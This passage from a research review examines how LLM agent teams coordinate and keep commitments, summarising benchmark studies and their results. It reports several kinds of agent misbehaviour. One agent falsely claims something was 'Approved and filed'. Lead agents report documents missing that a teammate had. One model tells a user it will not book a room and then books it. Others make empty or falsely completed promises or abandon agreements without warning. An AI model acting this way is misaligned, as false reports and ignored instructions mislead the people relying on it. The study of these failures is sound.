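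The problem began earlier, when Agent 1 said that the default should match Jinja's existing `sort` function and Agent 2 never confirmed this. A joint commitment requires both members to have the same goal *p*, but the status message suggests that these two were working towards slightly different functions. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message stating the exact default could have prevented the failure. STEAM's designers dealt with a similar problem by declaring which facts a teammate would need, such as the position of a tank. Here, somebody would have had to foresee that Agent 2 needed to know the default value.

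Some successful pairs confirmed details with each other. In one run, an agent announced that it would change lines 68–84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert its own code after line 84. This exchange resembles the requests and confirmations that Smith and Cohen defined, although nobody had given the agents that protocol. Khatua and colleagues found that such exchanges were rare and largely absent from failed runs.

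### Later models

Newer models have since replaced the five in this study. The project's website, CooperBench (2026), reported a full rerun in May with GPT-5.5, in which a single agent succeeded in 56 per cent of tasks and a pair in 51 per cent. This gap is much smaller than GPT-5's, but part of the improvement may come from the set-up, because the new pairs could fetch each other's code through the version-control system Git. This access also caused a new problem, as the two agents handed in identical code in 32 per cent of tasks, often after copying from each other until only one feature was left.

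A pair of GPT-5.5 agents did better than a single agent when one of the pair led. The lead combined their work, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. With this arrangement, the pair succeeded in 61 per cent of tasks. In a test on about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad reduced successes from 31 to 15, and removing the task list reduced them to 20. The pair also followed a protocol that had the lead spend time prompting its partner to mark items as done. Removing this protocol made almost no difference on the full set of tasks.

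Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs without a lead, using Claude Opus 4.8 and three models whose weights are public. Each agent had a request from a different developer. In *contradictory* tasks, both had to rewrite the same code, and simply combining two correct solutions would fail. In *complementary* tasks, they had to agree on how their parts would connect, such as whether one should pass the other a list or a dictionary. Claude Opus 4.8 had these success rates:

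| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

The other models made small but more consistent gains with messages. The last row suggests that much of the difficulty was finding out what the partner had to do. But in that arrangement, the researchers also told the agents to solve both problems together, and in 15 per cent of the conversations one agent did all the work.

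Unlike in CooperBench, messages waited in a file or an inbox until the recipient looked. The Claude agents left about a third of them unread, and read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. Jennings could treat a message as received once a known delay had passed, but this doesn't work if the recipient may never open it.

Even a clear agreement did not guarantee success. In some runs, each agent left combining the code to the other, much as a helicopter company once waited for a scout that its orders had not named. When the agents knew both requests, 61 per cent of the runs in which they chose an owner for the disputed code succeeded, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Choosing an owner may have helped, but the easier tasks may also have been easier to divide.

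Agents working in turn sometimes undid each other's work. Showing an agent the history of earlier edits doubled the share of handovers in which the second agent overwrote the first agent's work, from 15 to 30 per cent, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected that it might help. The second agent often mistook its partner's edits for failed attempts at its own task.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, in teams where a main agent could delegate work to helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. The main agent has the whole goal from the start, so these results don't show how well newer models would coordinate as equals.

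### Testing the value of a report

None of these studies compared agents given a model of joint commitment with agents that lacked one, so the idea that such a model would have prevented the agents' failures is an interpretation. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested the narrower question of how much an accurate report of a change would help.

In one experiment, a script changed a function in Django, a library for building websites, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version of the function. Each change worked by itself, but the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. When GPT-5.5 received a short message describing the script's completed change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

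This is good evidence that an accurate, timely report can prevent such failures. It does not show that agents would send one, because the researchers generated the messages themselves. They also designed the tasks to fail without this information. In 834 runs based on pairs of real Django changes, Xia and colleagues found only one such failure, possibly because human developers had already made those changes compatible.

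A partner can also leave a test that the next agent has to run. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), GPT-5.5 agents worked in turn, and the second often broke the first one's feature without noticing. When the first agent left an automatic check that the second had to keep passing, successes rose from 5 to 8 in a set of 14 tasks where this failure was common. In two sets where it was absent or less of a problem, successes fell by one. These samples are tiny, but the check has an advantage over a promise because the second agent can run it. Other systems record agents' commitments explicitly.

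### Agents that work for different people

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that represent different people or organizations and have their own private documents and permissions. They examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 kinds of failure. They relied heavily on automatic labelling and did not estimate how common these failures are. In some scenarios the agents were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller, so they would not have a joint commitment.

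In several of the failures, an agent reported a status falsely or not at all. Lead agents submitted the final document while still waiting for answers from teammates. The software gave them no way to tell whether an answer was coming or everyone was stuck waiting, the same uncertainty that a lost radio message creates. In a contract negotiation, a specialist told its lead that it had "Approved and filed" something, but the lead found no record of the approval.

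In other failures, a role went unfilled. Lead agents had a directory of specialists they could ask, but often contacted none of them and worked around the missing material. Some then wrote that a document had not been provided, although a teammate they had never contacted had it. Leads were much more likely to ask for help when their instructions said that a teammate had the documents.

Agents also acted on expired approvals. A team could include an approval's expiry in its irrelevance condition, but an agent that never checks the date would not notice the expiry or report it.

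## Language-model agents that record their commitments

An agent can easily overlook an approval's expiry date if the date is only a line in a long conversation. Several systems published in 2026 store commitments as structured records, so ordinary software can check who owes what to whom. Most of them are closer to Singh's model, in which a debtor owes something to a creditor, than to joint-intention theory.

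### A crafting table in Minecraft

In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents make and deliver things in the computer game Minecraft. Each agent has information that its partner needs. In one task, agent A has an order for a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them has to do the crafting. A should hand over planks if B has to craft the table, and the finished table if A does.

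The agents don't discuss this in ordinary language. A sends a short proposal that covers its own work and the work it wants from B. In simplified form:

```
SELF   obtain planks > deliver planks to B
REQ    B: craft a table from the planks > put it in the order chest
```

The proposal becomes a commitment, and then finished work, as follows:

1. *Respond.* B's software compares the request with what B privately knows. It accepts, rejects or makes a counter-offer, for example that A should craft the table first. A then writes a revised proposal. A rejection ends the exchange without a commitment.
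2. *Resolve.* Fixed rules check that the two parts fit together. The item, the quantity, the giver and the receiver must all match, and no step may depend on a later one. The commitment exists only once the proposal passes.
3. *Hand over.* A owes B the planks unconditionally. B owes the table only after the software has verified that it received the planks.
4. *Check.* The software looks in the agents' inventories and the order chest to see whether both did their parts.

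In a simpler version, the sender already knows who should do what, and the receiver just takes on the work requested.

With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pairs using these short proposals completed all 768 trials, and pairs that talked in ordinary language completed 766. The talking pairs needed 2.8 times as much output from the model and took an average of 6.2 seconds to produce a commitment, compared with 4.3 seconds for pairs using the short proposals. Because the talking pairs also had to finish with a structured commitment that the same software checked, the comparison does not show that agents do better with a record than without one.

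### Keeping the wrong commitment

Zhu and colleagues counted a commitment as *fulfilled* if the handover and the promised result both took place. The *task* succeeded only if the result also met the original requirements, including who was supposed to do which part. They ran 10,240 trials in which the sender had to work out the right division of work from a description in ordinary language:

| Outcome | Trials |
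|---|---|
| The agents formed no commitment | 508 |
| The handover failed | 12 |
| The receiver did not finish its part | 5 |
| The agents kept their commitment, but it was the wrong one | 2,181 |
| The task succeeded | 7,534 |

The agents kept 9,715 of the 9,732 commitments they formed (99.8 per cent), but in more than a fifth of all trials they agreed on the wrong work and then carried it out.

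These totals combine eight set-ups, some of which chose the division of work by simple text matching. In the four that used a small language model (0.8 billion parameters), the agents kept a wrong commitment in 1,607 of 7,680 trials. A stronger model makes this mistake less often. On a separate set of 640 descriptions, DeepSeek chose correctly 99.97 per cent of the time, compared with 95.9 per cent for the better version of the small model.

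In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the proposing agent a misleading counter-offer in 480 trials. The pairs formed 403 commitments and kept them all, but completed no tasks. With correct counter-offers, they formed 419 commitments, kept them all and completed the task in all 419 cases.

Jennings separated commitment to a goal from commitment to a plan because a plan can fail while the team is still committed to its goal. Here the agents carry out the plan but don't achieve the goal. GenCoord commits them only to the division of work, so they have no further obligations to each other once they finish it. A joint commitment to filling the order would last until they mutually believed that they had filled it, which would help if one of them noticed the mistake. If neither did, they would mutually believe that the order was complete, and the joint commitment would end too.

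### An invoice from request to verified end

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a record that also covers what happens when something goes wrong. In the mechanism, called RCM, an agent that can't do part of its work delegates that part to another agent. The *delegator* must manage the request, and the *delegatee* must do the work.

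Suppose agent A has to bill a client, but only agent B can use the accounting service. The example is invented, but the states are those of RCM:

1. *Requested.* A proposes an outcome, a test for whether B has achieved it, a deadline, and limits on what B may do and spend. B owes nothing yet and can suggest changes. A is already responsible for following up the request.
2. *Agreed.* B accepts a numbered version of the terms. Any change now needs a new agreement, and a message that refers to an old version produces an error.
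3. *Detached.* The agreed condition for starting now holds. For example, the client has confirmed the hours worked.
4. *Executing.* B reports that it has started, then reports its progress and any problems.
5. *Discharged.* B submits the invoice with evidence that it is correct, and A checks this against the agreed test. If the evidence is insufficient, the commitment stays open.

A commitment can end in four other ways. It is *violated* if A verifies that B missed a due outcome or broke one of the terms, *cancelled* if A calls off the work, *released* if A lets B go without recording a violation, and *expired* if time runs out first. Fixed rules block moves that don't fit the current state, such as starting work on a request that nobody has accepted.

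The *violated* state lets RCM describe a broken commitment, which the 1990 definition could not do. B's acceptance is on record, so a later failure doesn't erase the commitment.

After a violation, A can close the record and look for another agent, much as a STEAM team looks for a substitute scout, but A does this alone. A still owes the invoice to whoever asked for it. Likewise, if B delegates part of the work to a third agent, B is still answerable to A.

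### How much the record helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of 16 agents. They divided the software tools among them at random, so that no agent could complete a task alone. Claw-Eval consists of tasks such as operating several online services, with some deliberate failures. Claw-Eval-Live uses tasks based on current business workflows. The table compares RCM's scores with the best of ten other ways of organizing the agents:

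| Test | Model | RCM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |

On Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 agents using RCM reported every tool failure, while those using AgentVerse, the strongest alternative, reported 96 per cent. The systems differed more in how well they recovered. When RCM agents changed their approach after a failure, the change solved the problem 67 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for AgentVerse. Each system encountered different failures, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a duty to inform would have added little to the AgentVerse teams, which already reported nearly every failure.

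Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of RCM at a time. The Claw-Eval score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 without the delegator's explicit duties, to 56.6 without the sequence of states, to 50.4 without the delegatee's duties and to 46.7 without the message protocol. It also fell to 61.5 when they initially gave each task to the most suitable agent instead of to all 16. That change has little to do with recording commitments, but it lowered the score almost as much as removing the delegator's duties. Every reduced version scored below AgentVerse, so RCM's lead depends on the whole design.

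### How the records differ from a joint commitment

Nguyen and colleagues present RCM as a way to put Jennings's joint responsibility into practice, which makes it the theory's closest recent descendant. No published system for language-model agents seems to implement the full definition of joint intention, or STEAM's role-monitoring constraints, by name. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues for bringing back formal models of joint planning. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) discusses joint-intention theory but leaves out mutual belief because of the computation it requires in large teams. Its agents instead respond to local signals based on a shared objective, so they cannot explain their actions or track what their teammates intend.

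The two recorded forms differ from a joint commitment on every clause:

| | Joint commitment | GenCoord | RCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Every member, towards the team's goal | Two agents, each for its own part | The delegatee for the work, the delegator for managing it |
| What ends them? | Mutual belief that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant | A verified handover and result, or a failed check | The delegator's verification or withdrawal, or a deadline |
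| Whom must an agent tell about a problem? | The whole team | Nobody, because software checks the results | The other party to the record |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing further, once everyone knows | The attempt stops | The delegator can find a replacement |

The third row matters most in a larger team. Suppose A has also asked agent D to write a covering letter for the invoice, and B discovers that the client has gone out of business. B has to tell A but has no commitment to D. If A crashes or forgets to pass on the news, D keeps working on a useless letter. If all three shared a joint commitment, B would also have to make sure that D knew. RCM reduces the number of messages by making D depend on A for the news.

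B also can't end its commitment on its own if it finds that the work is impossible. It reports the problem, and A decides whether to cancel, release or revise the commitment. In joint-intention theory, B would stop at once and would only have to tell the others that the work is impossible.

A shared register might help D. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes one for industrial agents, in which intentions are shared objects that software can register, monitor and retire while the system is running. Violations can also be recorded without splitting a team into pairs. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026), which presents a formal logic rather than a working system, gives an example with three agents in which one breaks a joint commitment by not answering in a group chat and the other two remain committed to each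 other.

### Who may cancel a promise

A record is useful only if agents update it correctly. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an assistant in a simulated workplace chat. In one case, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to. Wei and colleagues followed Singh in holding that only Alice, someone she has named or someone authorized by the operator's policy can release the assistant from its promise.

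Without a stated policy, the six models they tested made two opposite mistakes. Some dropped the promise because a colleague with no right to cancel it told them to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83 per cent of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 89 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B more often, in 69 per cent of runs, kept a promise that Alice herself had cancelled. In these runs it would tell Alice it understood and wouldn't book the room, then book it a few turns later.

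An acknowledgment from a model like Qwen3.5-9B therefore shows that the message arrived, but not that the model will act on it later.

Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a ledger of their promises, and showed it to them again after every message. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6 per cent of the promises that Alice or her delegate had released it from, down from 67 per cent. But without a rule about who could cancel a promise, the models recorded between 42 and 85 per cent of invalid cancellations as valid, and the ledger made them stick to these mistakes as well as to their correct entries.

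GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly when given both the ledger and a one-paragraph rule, compared with 49 per cent with the rule alone and 43 per cent with the ledger alone. Qwen3.5-9B handled only 48 per cent correctly with both.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent may also promise something it was never able to do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, describe three ways in which this happens:

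- *Temporal failure.* An assistant says it will remind the user tomorrow, but it runs only when the user writes and has no scheduler. It won't be running when the time comes.
- *Agentive failure.* An assistant says that a colleague will call back, but it has no way of giving anyone that task. An agent can't commit another agent by itself.
- *Capability failure.* An assistant promises to email a summary but has no email tool.

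They gave five models 293 requests such as a reminder to pay the rent. A reply counted as a failure if it made an empty promise, falsely claimed to have done something, or promised something possible without calling the tool needed to do it. The table gives the share of failed replies:

| Model | No tools | No tools, but told its limits | With a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 25% | 19% |
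| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Most of the empty promises were temporal or capability failures, and agentive failures were rare for a general-purpose assistant. Without tools, the four smaller models failed in 46 per cent of replies overall. The automatic checker tended to overcount failures, but even after a strict correction Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5 per cent or more. Just over half of the requests came from templates, and the rate on real voice-assistant commands was 26 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies, so its low figures are less certain.

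These promises were to users, but an agent that made them to a teammate would violate two assumptions of joint-intention theory. The first is that a committed agent keeps running, so that it can pursue the goal, notice when the goal has ended and tell the others. An assistant that stops running after each reply can do none of this. The convoy drivers could take silence as a sign of commitment, but a teammate that did so here would be relying on a program that wasn't running.

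The second is that members have the goal they appear to have. An empty promise can mislead a teammate about this, even if the assistant making it is sincere. Telling the smaller models about their limits nearly halved their failures, which suggests that many of the failures came from mistaken assumptions about their own abilities. But a quarter of their replies still failed with this information.

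Other agents break promises they could have kept. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which studies agents that negotiate over resources, defines "agreement abandonment" as publicly committing to an action and then doing something else without warning, retraction or renegotiation. In the theory's terms, such an agent has neither pursued the goal nor told its partner that it has stopped.

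The designer of GRATE* knew what every program could do, and designers of language-model agents can check something similar. Tang and colleagues judged most promises by fixed rules, based on which tools the agent had and whether it would run again without a new message. Software could apply the same test before recording a commitment, and reject any that the agent has no means of keeping.

This would not catch an agent that has the right tool and doesn't use it. Even with a scheduler, the smaller models failed to call it for about 8 per cent of the promises that needed it. Telling them about their situation did not reduce this share. Having the model rewrite faulty replies did, but only by removing the promise, so the user still had no reminder.
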